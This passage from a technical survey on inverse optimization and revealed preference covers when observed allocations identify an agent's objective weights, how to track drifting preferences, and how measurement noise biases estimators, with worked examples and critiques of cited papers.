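To prove it, suppose that θ and θ′ both explain x̂. Each has its own multipliers, ν and ν′, and stationarity gives

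Aθ + b + Nᵀν = 0 and Aθ′ + b + Nᵀν′ = 0.

Multiplying both equations by P removes the multipliers, because PNᵀ = 0. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

PA(θ − θ′) = 0.

If PA has full column rank, θ − θ′ must be zero. The argument doesn't require θ and θ′ to be close, so the weights are globally identifiable.

The condition also limits how many weights one decision can determine. If N has r independent rows, P maps every vector into a space of dimension n − r, so the rank of PA is at most n − r. Full column rank means rank p, and therefore

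p ≤ n − r.

A single decision can determine the weights only if there are no more weights than uses minus independent constraints. For example, if the observer already knows that the planner spent a total of exactly 10 on three uses, any two of the amounts determine the third. The allocation then gives the observer only two new numbers, which are too few to determine three weights.

Meeting this limit does not guarantee full rank. Suppose a planner divides a binding budget over three uses and has two weights, one for the value of use 1 and one for the value of spending in general. This meets the limit, since there are 3 − 1 = 2 free dimensions. But the general weight affects only how much the planner would like to spend in total, which the budget fixes. Its column in A is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and P turns that column into zeros.

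### The invisible direction in the budget example

For the planner with a budget of 10, the gradient at (5, 4, 1) is x̂ − θ, so A = −I and b = x̂. With three uses and one binding constraint, PA has rank at most 2, too low to determine three weights. PA sends only multiples of (1, 1, 1) to zero, so adding the same amount to every weight leaves the allocation unchanged. For example, (7, 6, 3) explains the allocation as well as (6, 5, 2) does.

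The identified set is the half-line

θ = (5, 4, 1) + λ(1, 1, 1), with λ ≥ 0.

The observer does learn the differences between the weights. The weight on use 1 is 1 more than the weight on use 2, which is 3 more than the weight on use 3. The observer also learns that the weights are at least 5, 4 and 1, respectively.

Fixing the sum of the weights would pick one point on this half-line, but it would also assume how much the planner would spend with an unlimited budget. In a linear objective, this normalization is harmless because doubling every weight changes no choice from any menu. Moving along the planner's half-line, however, can change choices when the budget exceeds 10. With a budget of 15, a planner with weights (5, 4, 1) spends 10, one with (6, 5, 2) spends 13, and one with (7, 6, 3) spends all 15.

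Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Zheng and colleagues estimate weights to test whether an old decision is still good enough under new conditions, and they note that several weight vectors can give the same answer. For instance, suppose the planner's budget falls to 8 and someone proposes the allocation (4, 3, 1). Its cost is 1/3 above the lowest attainable cost under every weight vector on the half-line, so the observer can judge the proposal without knowing λ.

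Smaller budgets hide more. The table shows what the observer can conclude from each allocation when the true weights are (6, 5, 2).

| Budget | Allocation | Weights that explain it, with λ ≥ 0 | Dimension of the identified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (6, 5, 2) | only (6, 5, 2) | 0 |
| 10 | (5, 4, 1) | (5 + λ, 4 + λ, 1 + λ) | 1 |
| 5 | (3, 2, 0) | (3 + λ, 2 + λ, θ₃), with θ₃ ≤ λ | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5 + λ, θ₂, θ₃), with θ₂ ≤ λ and θ₃ ≤ λ | 3 |

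With a budget of 5, use 3 gets nothing, which gives the observer an upper limit on θ₃ relative to the other weights but no lower limit. With a budget of 0.5, the planner spends everything on use 1. That allocation is a corner of the menu, where the constraints keep it fixed under any small change in the weights, just as with a linear objective. The curvature of the cost therefore no longer helps determine the weights.

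### Slack constraints and multiplier signs

With a budget of 20, the planner spends 13 and leaves 7 unused. The budget multiplier is therefore zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights equal the allocation. In the rank condition, N has no rows, P is the identity matrix and PA = −I, which has full rank.

Cha's projector keeps the budget row even when the budget is slack. PA therefore has rank 2 and the condition fails, even though the allocation determines all three weights.

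Cha's proof that a zero KKT residual is equivalent to the KKT conditions shows that slack constraints have zero multipliers. The next step drops this information because it keeps only the projected gradient. The rank condition is still valid, but it misses some cases in which the weights are unique. Cha claims only that the condition is sufficient.

Building N from only the binding constraints recovers this information, but the condition is still not necessary, because it also ignores the signs of the multipliers. In the budget example, λ ≥ 0 cuts the line of candidates down to a half-line. In other problems, the signs can leave a single point. Suppose an agent has one unknown weight θ and minimizes

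½(x₁² + x₂²) − θx₁ − (10 − θ)x₂

with x₁ ≤ 6 and x₂ ≤ 4. The agent would like θ units of the first use and 10 − θ of the second, and takes as much of each as the caps allow. If the choice is (6, 4), both caps bind, so P is zero and PA has rank zero. But reaching the first cap requires θ ≥ 6, and reaching the second requires 10 − θ ≥ 4. Together they give θ = 6.

Such cases are rare because they require binding constraints whose multipliers are exactly zero. When every binding constraint has a positive multiplier and nothing else restricts the weights, the condition based on binding constraints is also necessary. Suppose PAd = 0 for some nonzero d. Then Ad is a combination of the rows of N, so a change in the multipliers can offset a change in the weights along d. If the change is small enough, the multipliers stay positive and the new weights explain the decision as well as the true ones.

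### Objectives without a known term

Cha's condition cannot hold if the cost has no known term. Then b = 0 and the true weights satisfy PAθ = 0, so PA cannot have full column rank unless the true weights are all zero. This is expected because, without a known term, the observer can at best identify the weights up to scale.

For this case, Ahmadi and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition. If the binding constraints block only a single direction, as one smooth binding constraint does, and the multiplier is positive, the weights are unique up to scale exactly when A itself, without the projection, has full column rank. This allows as many weights as there are uses, one more than Cha's count allows with one constraint. The extra weight is possible because the unknown multiplier scales with the weights, so normalizing the weights also removes the freedom in the multiplier.

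For example, suppose a planner wants 6 units in use 1 and 5 in use 2 but has a budget of only 8. The planner minimizes

½θ₁(x₁ − 6)² + ½θ₂(x₂ − 5)²

and chooses (5, 3), which leaves use 1 short by 1 unit and use 2 short by 2. At the optimum, a little more spending must be worth the same in both uses, so θ₁ = 2θ₂. With weights that sum to one, the only answer is (2/3, 1/3).

If the budget were 12, this planner would meet both targets and choose (6, 5) under any positive weights. A would be a matrix of zeros, so the observer would learn nothing about the relative weights. In the earlier example, an ample budget determined every weight because each weight was the amount the planner wanted. Here the targets are known and the weights only measure how bad it is to miss them, so the observer can learn about the weights only if the planner misses some of the targets.

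Ahmadi and colleagues note that with two or more uses, their condition never applies at a corner, because the constraints there block more than one direction.

### Cha's benchmarks and the noiseless test

Cha tests the rank condition on two synthetic allocation problems that use no field data. The first, inspired by hospital capacity, has 5 uses, 2 constraints and 3 weights, each between 0 and 5. The second, modelled loosely on power dispatch, has 4 uses, 1 constraint and 3 weights, each between 0 and 2.

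Both costs contain the terms

(ρ/2)‖x‖² − β(Gθ)·x,

where ρ and β are known positive numbers and G is a known matrix that converts the three weights into a value for each use. The first cost adds a penalty for departing from a reference allocation, and the second adds a known linear charge. The added terms don't involve θ, so A = −βG in both problems and the condition requires PG to have rank 3.

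That is the highest rank either problem allows, since 5 − 2 and 4 − 1 both equal 3. Another independent binding constraint would leave only two dimensions for three weights. This would normally happen, for example, if one of the uses received nothing, because its constraint x_i ≥ 0 would add a row to N. Cha assumes in the main formulas that this doesn't happen.

In the noiseless test, where the observed decisions are exact, Cha compares a version of each problem that satisfies the rank condition with one designed to violate it.

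| Benchmark | Error with full rank, range | Error without full rank, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 1.7 to 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.37 (0.91 to 9.09) |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 1.5 to 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.24 (1.02 to 5.01) |

Errors near 10⁻¹⁵ are about the size of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the recovery with full rank is effectively exact. Given the proof, this mostly confirms that the code works. It is weak evidence of how well the method would handle imperfect data, because full rank doesn't limit how much small errors can be magnified.

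The large errors without full rank show that perfect data can't make up for a missing dimension. Their size means little, though, because many weight vectors fit equally well and the error depends on which one the algorithm returns. The largest errors also exceed what the stated limits on the weights allow. If all three weights lie between 0 and 2, two weight vectors can be at most 2√3, or about 3.46, apart, but the largest error in the second benchmark is 5.01. In the first benchmark, the greatest possible distance is about 8.66 and the largest error is 9.09. Either the estimates in this test went outside the limits, or the reported errors are not ordinary distances between the weights of a single period.

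## What several decisions determine when the weights may move

When one decision is consistent with many weights, the observer can look at more decisions. How much these narrow the possible weights depends on how the menus differ and how far the weights may have moved between decisions. As before, the observer records each decision exactly and the agent optimizes exactly.

### Fixed weights and varied menus

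If the weights never change, they must lie in the identified set of every period, so the observer can intersect the sets. The agent who chose (4/3, 4/3) from the first menu has a w₁ between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose this agent now faces a second menu,

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0,

and chooses (1, 1), which is worth 1 because the weights sum to one. The corner (5/3, 0) is worth 5w₁/3, so w₁ can be at most 0.6. The corner (0, 2) is worth 2w₂, so w₂ can be at most 0.5 and w₁ must be at least 0.5. With fixed weights, w₁ therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

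The second menu is more informative because its constraints trade off the two uses at more similar rates. Giving up a unit of use 1 frees capacity for 1 unit of use 2 under one constraint and 1.5 units under the other, and the ratio w₁/w₂ must lie between those rates. On the first menu the rates were 1/2 and 2. The new range lies inside the old one, so the first decision adds nothing once the observer knows the second.

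For objectives whose gradient is linear in the weights, Cha extends the rank condition to several periods by stacking the matrices P₁A₁, …, P_TA_T. The difference d between two candidates for constant weights must satisfy P_tA_td = 0 in every period, so the weights are unique if the stacked matrix has full column rank, even if no single P_tA_t does.

The planner with a budget of 10 shows which changes of menu help. The observer couldn't see movements along (1, 1, 1), and a budget of 9 or 12 would hide the same direction, provided that the budget still binds and every use gets something. Suppose instead that use 1 becomes twice as expensive, so that the constraint is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 13. With weights (6, 5, 2), the planner now chooses (4, 4, 1). The two decisions require

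θ = (5 + λ, 4 + λ, 1 + λ) and θ = (4 + 2λ′, 4 + λ′, 1 + λ′).

The second entries give λ = λ′, and the first entries then give λ = 1. Each decision alone is consistent with a half-line of weights, but the half-lines meet only at (6, 5, 2).

### Limits on how far the weights can move

Intersecting the identified sets from different periods is justified only if the weights did not change. If they did, the first period's weights may lie outside the second period's identified set. To learn about one period from a decision in another, the observer has to assume something about how far the weights can move.

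Suppose w₁ can change by at most 0.05 between periods. Since it was between 0.5 and 0.6 in the second period, it was between 0.45 and 0.65 in the first. The table shows how the first-period range depends on this limit.

| Largest change in w₁ | Range of w₁ in the first period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.667 |
| 0.167 or more | 0.333 to 0.667 |

In the last row, the second decision no longer narrows the range given by the first. A longer gap between decisions has the same effect as a looser limit. If the limit is 0.05 per period and the second menu comes four periods after the first, w₁ can move by 0.2 in between, so the second decision again doesn't narrow the range.

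For a longer record, the observer can make one pass in each direction. The forward pass widens the set of possible weights by the limit on movement between periods, keeps the part that lies in the next period's identified set, and repeats. The backward pass does the same from the end. The weights that both passes keep in a given period are exactly those on some path that fits the whole record.

With several weights, even a tight limit on their movement can leave a wide range of possible values. Suppose the planner's weight vector can move by at most 0.1 between the decisions (5, 4, 1) and (4, 4, 1). The point (5 + λ, 4 + λ, 1 + λ) is |λ − 1|/√3 from the second half-line, so λ can be anything from about 0.83 to 1.17. The first-period weights can then be as far as 0.3 from (6, 5, 2), three times the limit, because the two half-lines meet at an angle of only about 19 degrees.

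If nothing limits how the weights move between periods, each decision constrains only the weights for its own period. The model can then fit any record in which every decision is optimal under some weights, so comparing periods can't refute it. The observer also can't confirm that preferences were stable, because moving weights can produce overlapping identified sets too.

### Path variation and the least movement

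Instead of limiting each step, the observer can limit the total. The path variation of a sequence of weights is

V_T = ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_{T−1}‖.

A single jump of 0.2 and twenty steps of 0.01 in the same direction have the same path variation, so V_T does not distinguish a shock from gradual drift. A weight that rises by 0.1 and falls back by the same amount adds 0.2. If a limit on the total lets w₁ move by only 0.05 over the whole record, a decision from ten periods later is as informative as one from the next period. A limit on each step instead lets the weight move further over ten periods than over one, so the later decision is less informative.

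The observer can't calculate V_T without knowing the weights, but can find the least movement that would explain the record:

minimize ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_{T−1}‖ subject to θ_t ∈ Θ_t for every t,

where Θ_t is the identified set of period t. The minimum is zero if some constant weights explain every decision. Otherwise it is a lower bound on the true path variation, as long as the assumed form of the objective is right. The problem is convex if the identified sets are, and the same sum can serve as a penalty when no path fits exactly.

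For example, suppose the agent had chosen (2, 0) from the first menu and then (1, 1) from the second. The first choice requires w₁ to be at least 2/3, and the second requires it to be at most 0.6. The weight must have fallen by at least 1/15, or about 0.067, so an observer who had set the limit at 0.05 would have to give up either the limit or the model. If the agent alternated between these two choices for ten periods, the weight would have to move nine times, by a total of at least 0.6.

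The true movement can be much larger than the minimum the data require. In the two-period version, w₁ may have fallen from 1 to 0.5. An estimated path can also move when the data don't require it to. For the original pair of choices, (4/3, 4/3) and (1, 1), estimating w₁ in each period by the midpoint of its range gives 0.5 and 0.55, an apparent rise of 0.05, though any constant w₁ between 0.5 and 0.6 explains both choices.

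### Constant weights that fit every period

Cha proves that if one weight vector θ̄ explains every decision, the true weights were constant. The proof applies the local identifiability result in each period. If θ̄ explains the decision in period t and the weights are unique there, then θ̄ = θ_t. Since this holds for every t, all the θ_t are equal.

The menus show why uniqueness matters. If the true w₁ moves from 0.4 to 0.55, the agent chooses (4/3, 4/3) and then (1, 1), as before, and a constant w₁ of 0.55 fits both choices. The proposition does not cover this case because neither menu determines the weights uniquely.

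Even local uniqueness in every period isn't enough for the proposition as Cha states it. Suppose again that the agent minimizes ½(x − θ²)², and that θ moves from 2 to −2. Each value is locally identifiable, but the agent chooses x = 4 in both periods, so θ̄ = 2 explains both choices. Cha's proof rules this out by assuming that θ̄ is close enough to every θ_t, but the proposition omits that assumption. The assumption is unnecessary if the weights are globally unique in each period, which full column rank ensures when the gradient is linear in the weights.

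The reverse inference is safer. If no constant weights fit every decision, the weights must have moved, even if several sets of weights fit the decision in each period. This still assumes that each decision is exactly optimal and that the objective has the right form, since a wrong form can also rule out all constant weights.

### A portfolio theorem that needs repair

Varied menus can't remove a freedom that every menu leaves open. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, overlook one in a model of an investor who divides a portfolio over n assets so as to

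maximize μ·x − (θ/2)xᵀΣx − c·x subject to x₁ + … + xₙ = 1 and x ≥ 0.

The observer knows the expected returns μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each return varies and how the returns vary together. Both μ and Σ can change from period to period. The observer doesn't know the investor's risk aversion, a single number θ, or the vector c of costs per unit held, both of which stay fixed.

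Their theorem gives three conditions under which θ and c are unique. Σ must be positive definite in every period. The binding constraints, which identify the assets the investor leaves out, must differ between at least two periods. θ and c must also be normalized in some way.

But suppose every entry of c rises by the same amount k. The holdings sum to one, so the cost of every portfolio also rises by k and no choice changes in any market. The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the stationarity condition,

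θΣ_tx_t + c = μ_t − λ_t1 + ν_t,

where 1 is a vector of ones, λ_t is the multiplier on the sum of the holdings and ν_t holds the multipliers on x ≥ 0. It then subtracts the conditions for two candidates and obtains

(θ₁ − θ₂)Σ_tx_t + (c₁ − c₂) = 0.

This step assumes that both candidates have the same multipliers, but the multipliers can differ. For example, raising every cost by k while lowering λ_t by k satisfies stationarity exactly.

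Cha and colleagues suggest two normalizations. One restricts θ to a range from zero to some maximum, but does not restrict c. The other requires c to have length one, which can still leave two solutions. With two assets, for example, the costs (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) both have length one and imply the same choices, because they differ by the constant 1.4. Also requiring the costs to be nonnegative rules out the second solution. This works for any number of assets, because the other solution of length one subtracts twice the average cost from every entry, which makes the smallest entry negative.

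The paper uses the normalization to handle a different freedom, multiplying θ and c by a common factor. This rescaling generally changes the investor's choices, because the expected return μ·x is known and fixes the scale. A simpler convention would be to set one asset's cost to zero and read the others as differences from it.

The theorem would still fail with a better normalization, because its condition on binding constraints is also too weak. Suppose two uncorrelated assets each have variance 1, and an investor has θ = 1 and costs (0.8, 0.6). In one market, the first asset's expected return is 0.4 higher than the second's, and the investor holds (0.6, 0.4). In another, it is 2 higher, and the investor holds only the first asset. The binding constraints differ, as the theorem requires, but an investor with θ = 1.5 and a cost difference of 0.1 instead of 0.2 would make the same choices.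 Costs of about (0.755, 0.655) have that difference, are nonnegative and have length one.

The trouble is that the second market gives only an inequality. Replace it with one in which the return difference is 0.6. The first investor now holds (0.7, 0.3). Writing Δ for the cost difference, the two markets give

0.2θ + Δ = 0.4 and 0.4θ + Δ = 0.6,

so θ = 1 and Δ = 0.2. Here the investor holds both assets both times, so the theorem's condition fails although the data determine everything except the common level of costs. The stacked rank condition gets this case right once one cost is set to zero. The paper's proof that its estimator converges to the true values relies on the theorem, so it needs the same repair.

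If risk aversion may also change freely from period to period, two assets are never enough to recover the preferences. Each market in which the investor holds both assets adds one equation and one unknown, so the cost difference is always one unknown too many. With three assets, each market in which the investor holds all three adds two equations and still only one unknown, so two markets can be enough if the costs stay fixed. Holding part of the objective constant can therefore replace a limit on how much the weights move.

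### Afriat's inequalities

In all these examples the observer knew the form of the objective, but revealed preference does not require that knowledge. According to Polisson and Renou's *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (2016), Afriat was the first to find necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite record of spending to come from utility maximization.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, give the theorem in a form that extends easily to changing tastes. Let x_t be the bundle bought at prices p_t. An increasing, concave utility function explains the whole record exactly when there are numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

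u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought in period t, and λ_t is the multiplier on that period's budget, which is the marginal utility of money. The inequality holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent, and at an optimum the slope of the tangent is λ_tp_t. Conversely, if the numbers exist, we can construct a utility function that explains the record by replacing x_s with any bundle x and taking the smallest right-hand side over all periods t. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can check whether the numbers exist.

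Recall the shopper who bought (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). In each period the other bundle was cheaper by 3, so the inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive multipliers.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the shopper's income grew so fast that each new budget could buy anything an earlier one could, the record would contain no contradiction however much tastes had changed. Stable prices cause a similar problem. *It's complicated* (2026) uses revealed preference to test whether preferences are the same for singles and couples. In the Dutch LISS panel, with 605 couples and 463 singles observed in 2009, 2010 and 2012, the test rejects stability with a reported p-value of 0.000. In Russian data for 2012 to 2014, it does not reject stability, with a p-value of 0.138. The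 paper attributes failures to reject over three consecutive years partly to prices that varied too little to give the test much power.

### Changing tastes and tobacco

When a record fails Afriat's test, the next step is to ask how much tastes must have changed. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, had already measured departures from revealed preference by perturbing preferences. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, built a model around the idea. Utility in period t is

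v(x) + α_t·x,

where v is a fixed function of unknown form and the taste shifters α_t add to the marginal utility of each good. They are objective weights that may move, attached to a base that stays put. The inequalities become

v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) − α_t·(x_s − x_t),

together with α_t ≤ λ_tp_t for each good, which keeps v increasing.

Dividing α_t by λ_t converts the shift into money. The consumer behaves like someone with fixed tastes v who faces the virtual prices p_t − α_t/λ_t, so a weakening taste for a good acts like a tax on it. Suppose the shopper's taste for good 1 weakened enough before the second purchase to raise that good's virtual price from 1 to 3. At virtual prices, the bundle (4, 1) would then have cost 14 and the chosen bundle (1, 4) only 11. The contradiction disappears because the second purchase no longer reveals a preference for (1, 4) over (4, 1).

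If tastes for every good can shift in every period, the model can explain anything. Adams and colleagues prove that shifts in the taste for a single good are enough to explain any finite record, provided that the quantity of that good is different in every period. Their proof adapts a result by the economist Hal Varian about goods with unobserved prices. It sets the virtual price of the good so high in every period that the quantity of that good determines every cost comparison. A chosen bundle is then revealed preferred only to bundles with less of that good. Ranking bundles by the amount of one good can't produce a cycle, so Afriat's conditions hold.

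Some path of tastes always fits, so the study finds a small one by minimizing the sum of squared shifts α_t² from a baseline, subject to the inequalities. This differs from minimizing path variation, because a taste that falls once and stays low adds to path variation only when it falls, but adds to the sum of squares in every later period too.

The size of α_t also depends on the units of utility, which is why the study reports α_t/λ_t, the change in willingness to pay. But a small α_t doesn't guarantee a small α_t/λ_t. With α₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1, the shopper's two purchases require α₂ ≤ −(1 + λ₂). As λ₂ approaches zero, the smallest possible size of α₂ falls toward 1, but the implied change in willingness to pay grows without limit. More purchases can keep λ₂ from shrinking, but the path with the smallest shifts in utility still may not have the smallest shifts in money.

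The data come from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, which records the spending of about 7,000 randomly chosen households a year. Adams and colleagues used every second year from 1980 to 2000 and people who were 25 to 35 years old in 1980, split by whether they had stayed in school past the minimum leaving age of 15. Because the survey interviews different households each year, they followed percentiles instead of individuals, using the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending to represent light, moderate and heavy smokers. This treats each percentile as one consumer, which requires that changing tastes never reorder smokers within an education group.

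Growing incomes would have weakened the test. The study therefore estimates what each group would buy if its total spending in each period were just enough to afford the previous period's bundle. The table gives the estimated tobacco shares under these adjusted budgets.

| Smokers | Left school by 15, 1980 and 2000 | Stayed longer, 1980 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% and 3.0% | 1.3% and 0% |
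| Moderate | 8.3% and 6.7% | 3.6% and 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% and 9.4% | 7.1% and 2.5% |

Tobacco also became more expensive relative to other goods over these years, but the higher price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved further away from tobacco in the more educated group, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two education groups do not overlap. The intervals do overlap among heavy smokers, and in several periods the less educated heavy smokers show no significant departure from their 1980 tastes.

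Given the assumptions about percentiles and budgets, these results are evidence against fixed tastes, but not that tastes changed for tobacco in particular, since the theorem guarantees that shifts in tobacco tastes could explain almost any record. The choice of tobacco rests on outside grounds, chiefly the spread of information about its health effects, so changed beliefs may account for some of the shift. All six groups share one function v, and the study measures tastes relative to less educated heavy smokers in 1980. A light smoker's distance from that baseline therefore includes lasting differences between people as well as change over time.

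The difference by education is less robust than the overall change. When the study splits each group at the median share of spending on alcohol, the gap is statistically significant only for moderate smokers who drink little. The paper concludes that the gap is present in every group except heavy smokers who also drink heavily, which is a stronger claim than its results support.

### One change at an unknown date

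Aprem and Krishnamurthy use the same linear shift but let it happen only once. Utility is v(x) before some date τ and v(x) + α·x from then on, with α constant. For a given τ, the inequalities are linear in the unknowns v_t, λ_t and α, so the observer can solve one linear program for each possible date and see which dates fit the data.

This model can fail to explain the data, unlike one that allows unrestricted shifts in the taste for one good. Suppose the shopper's two purchases repeat, so the bundles are (4, 1), (1, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 4) at the same alternating prices. Wherever the observer places a single change, at least two contradictory purchases fall on the same side, but a taste for good 1 that shifts every period explains all four.

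If the observer records the bundles with error, there may be no date that fits exactly. The method then calculates how far the inequalities must be relaxed for each date and picks the date that needs the least relaxation. In 1,000 simulated records with two goods and a change at period 26, the method detected the change about as well as CUSUM, a standard method that was given the utility functions from before and after the change.

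They also applied the method to the Yahoo! Buzz Game, a fantasy market in which players traded shares in technologies according to how often people searched for them. The data cover two competing wireless technologies, WiFi and WiMAX, from April 1 to April 29, 2005. Daily search scores take the place of prices, and daily average share prices take the place of quantities. The full record fails Afriat's test, but the part up to April 17 passes. The whole record fits if preferences change on April 18, and the smallest shift that works is α = (0, 5.9), a rise in the value of WiMAX just after Intel announced a WiMAX chip.

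The timing is suggestive, but a pass up to April 17 doesn't show that tastes were constant until then, for the same reason that a common weight vector doesn't prove constant weights. Several change dates can fit the same record if the choices near the change would have been optimal both before and after it. The number 5.9 has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the arbitrary value chosen for λ₁. The budget is probably the weakest assumption. Afriat's theorem applies to someone who can afford some bundles and not others at the recorded prices, but the players did not buy anything at prices set by search scores.

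## Noisy and suboptimal decisions

So far we have assumed that the observer records every decision exactly and that the agent always chooses the best allocation on the menu. Aswani and colleagues list three ways real data fail to meet such assumptions: the observer may measure the decision with error, the agent may miss the optimum, or the agent's objective may not have the form the observer assumed. Some of the resulting errors in the weights disappear as the observer collects more data, but others remain, and a few look just like a change in preferences.

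### A residual estimate that stays wrong

Consider an agent who picks a single amount x to minimize

γx²/2 − cx.

The benefit per unit, c, is known and equals 2 in half the periods and 4 in the other half. The objective weight γ is unknown, and its true value is 2. The gradient γx − c is zero at x = c/γ, so the agent chooses x = 1 when c = 2 and x = 2 when c = 4.

The observer records x̂ = x + w, where the error w averages zero, has variance 0.5 and is independent of c. No constraint binds, so the KKT residual is just the gradient at the recorded amount, γx̂ − c. The value of γ that minimizes its average square is

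γ̂ = (average of cx̂) / (average of x̂²).

As the record grows, the numerator tends to (2·1 + 4·2)/2 = 5, because the errors are unrelated to c and cancel. The denominator tends to 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, because squared errors don't cancel. The estimate therefore tends to the wrong value, 5/3, and more data doesn't correct it.

Splitting the expected loss into two parts shows what goes wrong. For a candidate γ it equals

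10(γ/2 − 1)² + 0.5γ².

The first part measures how well γ explains the true decisions and is zero at γ = 2. The second part comes from the noise, and the observer can reduce it by choosing a smaller γ. Econometricians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

Fitting the decisions themselves avoids it. The expected squared distance between x̂ and the prediction c/γ is

10(1/2 − 1/γ)² + 0.5.

The noise now adds the same 0.5 to every candidate's score, so the estimate tends to 2. The suboptimality loss gives an estimate in between. This loss is γ/2 times the squared distance, so the noise adds 0.25γ and the estimate tends to √(10/3), about 1.83.

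Suppose the first half of the record is exact and the second half has errors of variance 0.5. The residual estimate falls from 2 to 1.67 even though the agent's preference never changed, which is false drift. With a moving window, the estimated weight would fall gradually, passing 1.82 when half the window was noisy. Better record-keeping would produce an equally false rise.

The observer can detect the mistake from the average decisions, which would be 1.2 and 2.4 if γ had really fallen to 5/3 but stay at 1 and 2. To correct the estimate, the observer can get the error variance from repeated decisions at the same c and subtract it from the denominator, which gives 5/2.5 = 2. Another way is to choose γ so that c times the residual averages zero, which gives 10/5 = 2. In econometric terms, c is an instrument, a variable related to the true decision but not to the error.

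### Errors that do not average out

Least squares on decisions works here because the errors average zero at every value of c. It doesn't matter whether the agent makes them in choosing or the observer makes them in recording, because random errors with the same variance produce the same data.

The table shows the value that each estimate approaches when something more systematic goes wrong.

| Problem | Recorded amounts | Squared residual | Suboptimality | Squared decision distance |
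|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random error with variance 0.5 | 1 or 2, plus the error | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2 |
| The agent always stops 10% short | 0.9 or 1.8 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| The observer overlooks a benefit of 1 per unit | 1.5 or 2.5 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.54 |

An agent who always stops 10% short chooses the same allocations as one with γ = 2.22 who optimizes perfectly. All three losses are zero at that value, so the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

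The overlooked benefit does leave a misfit, and it creates another kind of false drift. If c later rises to 20 or 40, the agent chooses 10.5 or 20.5, and the least-squares estimate moves from 1.54 to 1.94 because the overlooked benefit stays the same and matters less relative to the larger c. So when estimated weights change at the same time as prices or capacities, a wrong model is a serious alternative explanation to changed preferences.

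### Errors near a constraint

In the example above, the bias arose because the unknown weight multiplies the noisy amount. Aswani and colleagues prove that the KKT residual and the variational-inequality gap can fail even when the noise enters the gradient additively. Their agent minimizes x² − (θ + u)x with x between 0 and 10. The true θ is 10, the observer knows that θ lies between 0 and 10, and u is a known input that is 0 or 20 with equal probability. Without the cap on x, the minimizer would be (θ + u)/2, which is 5 or 15, so the agent chooses 5 or 10. Each recorded choice is off by 1 in either direction, so the observer sees 4, 6, 9 or 11.

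When u is 20, the agent chooses 10 whatever θ is, so these decisions provide no information about θ. With only the records where u = 0, both methods would converge to the correct value. But adding the records where u = 20 moves the limit of the KKT-residual estimate to about 6.59 and that of the variational-inequality estimate to about 9.84.

The record of 9 suggests that the agent stopped short of the cap. If so, the multiplier should be zero and θ + 20 should equal 18, which gives θ = −2. A larger θ could explain the record with a positive multiplier, but the KKT residual penalizes positive multipliers on slack constraints. Minimizing the residual balances these errors and lowers the estimate of θ. These records don't affect the estimate from least squares on decisions, because every allowed θ predicts 10 for them.

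The planner with a budget of 5 has the same problem. From the true allocation, (3, 2, 0), the observer can infer only that θ₁ exceeds θ₃ by at least 3, which is correct because the true difference is 4. If the observer records (2.9, 2, 0.1) instead, every use seems to receive something, so stationarity appears to hold with equality and the observer wrongly infers that the difference is exactly 2.8.

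A record can also lie outside the menu, as the 11 does. *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning* (Dong, Chen and Zeng, 2018) allows for this and measures the distance from such a record to the predicted decision. Moving the record onto the menu before measuring that distance can make errors one-sided. For example, if a use truly receives nothing and the observer replaces negative records with zero, the average record is positive.

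Modeling the agent as imperfect doesn't remove the bias. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) proves that the KKT and variational-inequality estimators remain inconsistent for agents who come within some tolerance of the optimum. Noise makes the recorded decisions look worse than the real ones. In the example with γ = 2, errors of variance 0.5 make an agent who optimizes perfectly appear to lose 0.5 per decision on average, a fifth of the average net benefit of 2.5 that the agent actually obtains.

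### When more data leads to the right weights

A statistician calls an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as the record grows. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the squared decision distance is consistent under three main conditions:

- The recorded decision equals an optimal decision plus an error that averages zero, has finite variance and is independent of both the true decision and the conditions the agent faced.
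- Any wrong θ predicts a different decision under conditions that occur with positive probability.
- For any given θ, the conditions produce ties between optimal decisions with probability zero.

They also assume a convex forward problem, bounded menus with an interior, and a closed and bounded set of candidate weights.

The proof generalizes the calculation for γ. Because the errors are independent of the true decision and average zero, the expected loss of any candidate is the expected squared distance between its prediction and the true decision, plus the variance of the error. The variance is the same for every candidate, and the distance is zero at the true weights and, by the condition on wrong θ, positive everywhere else.

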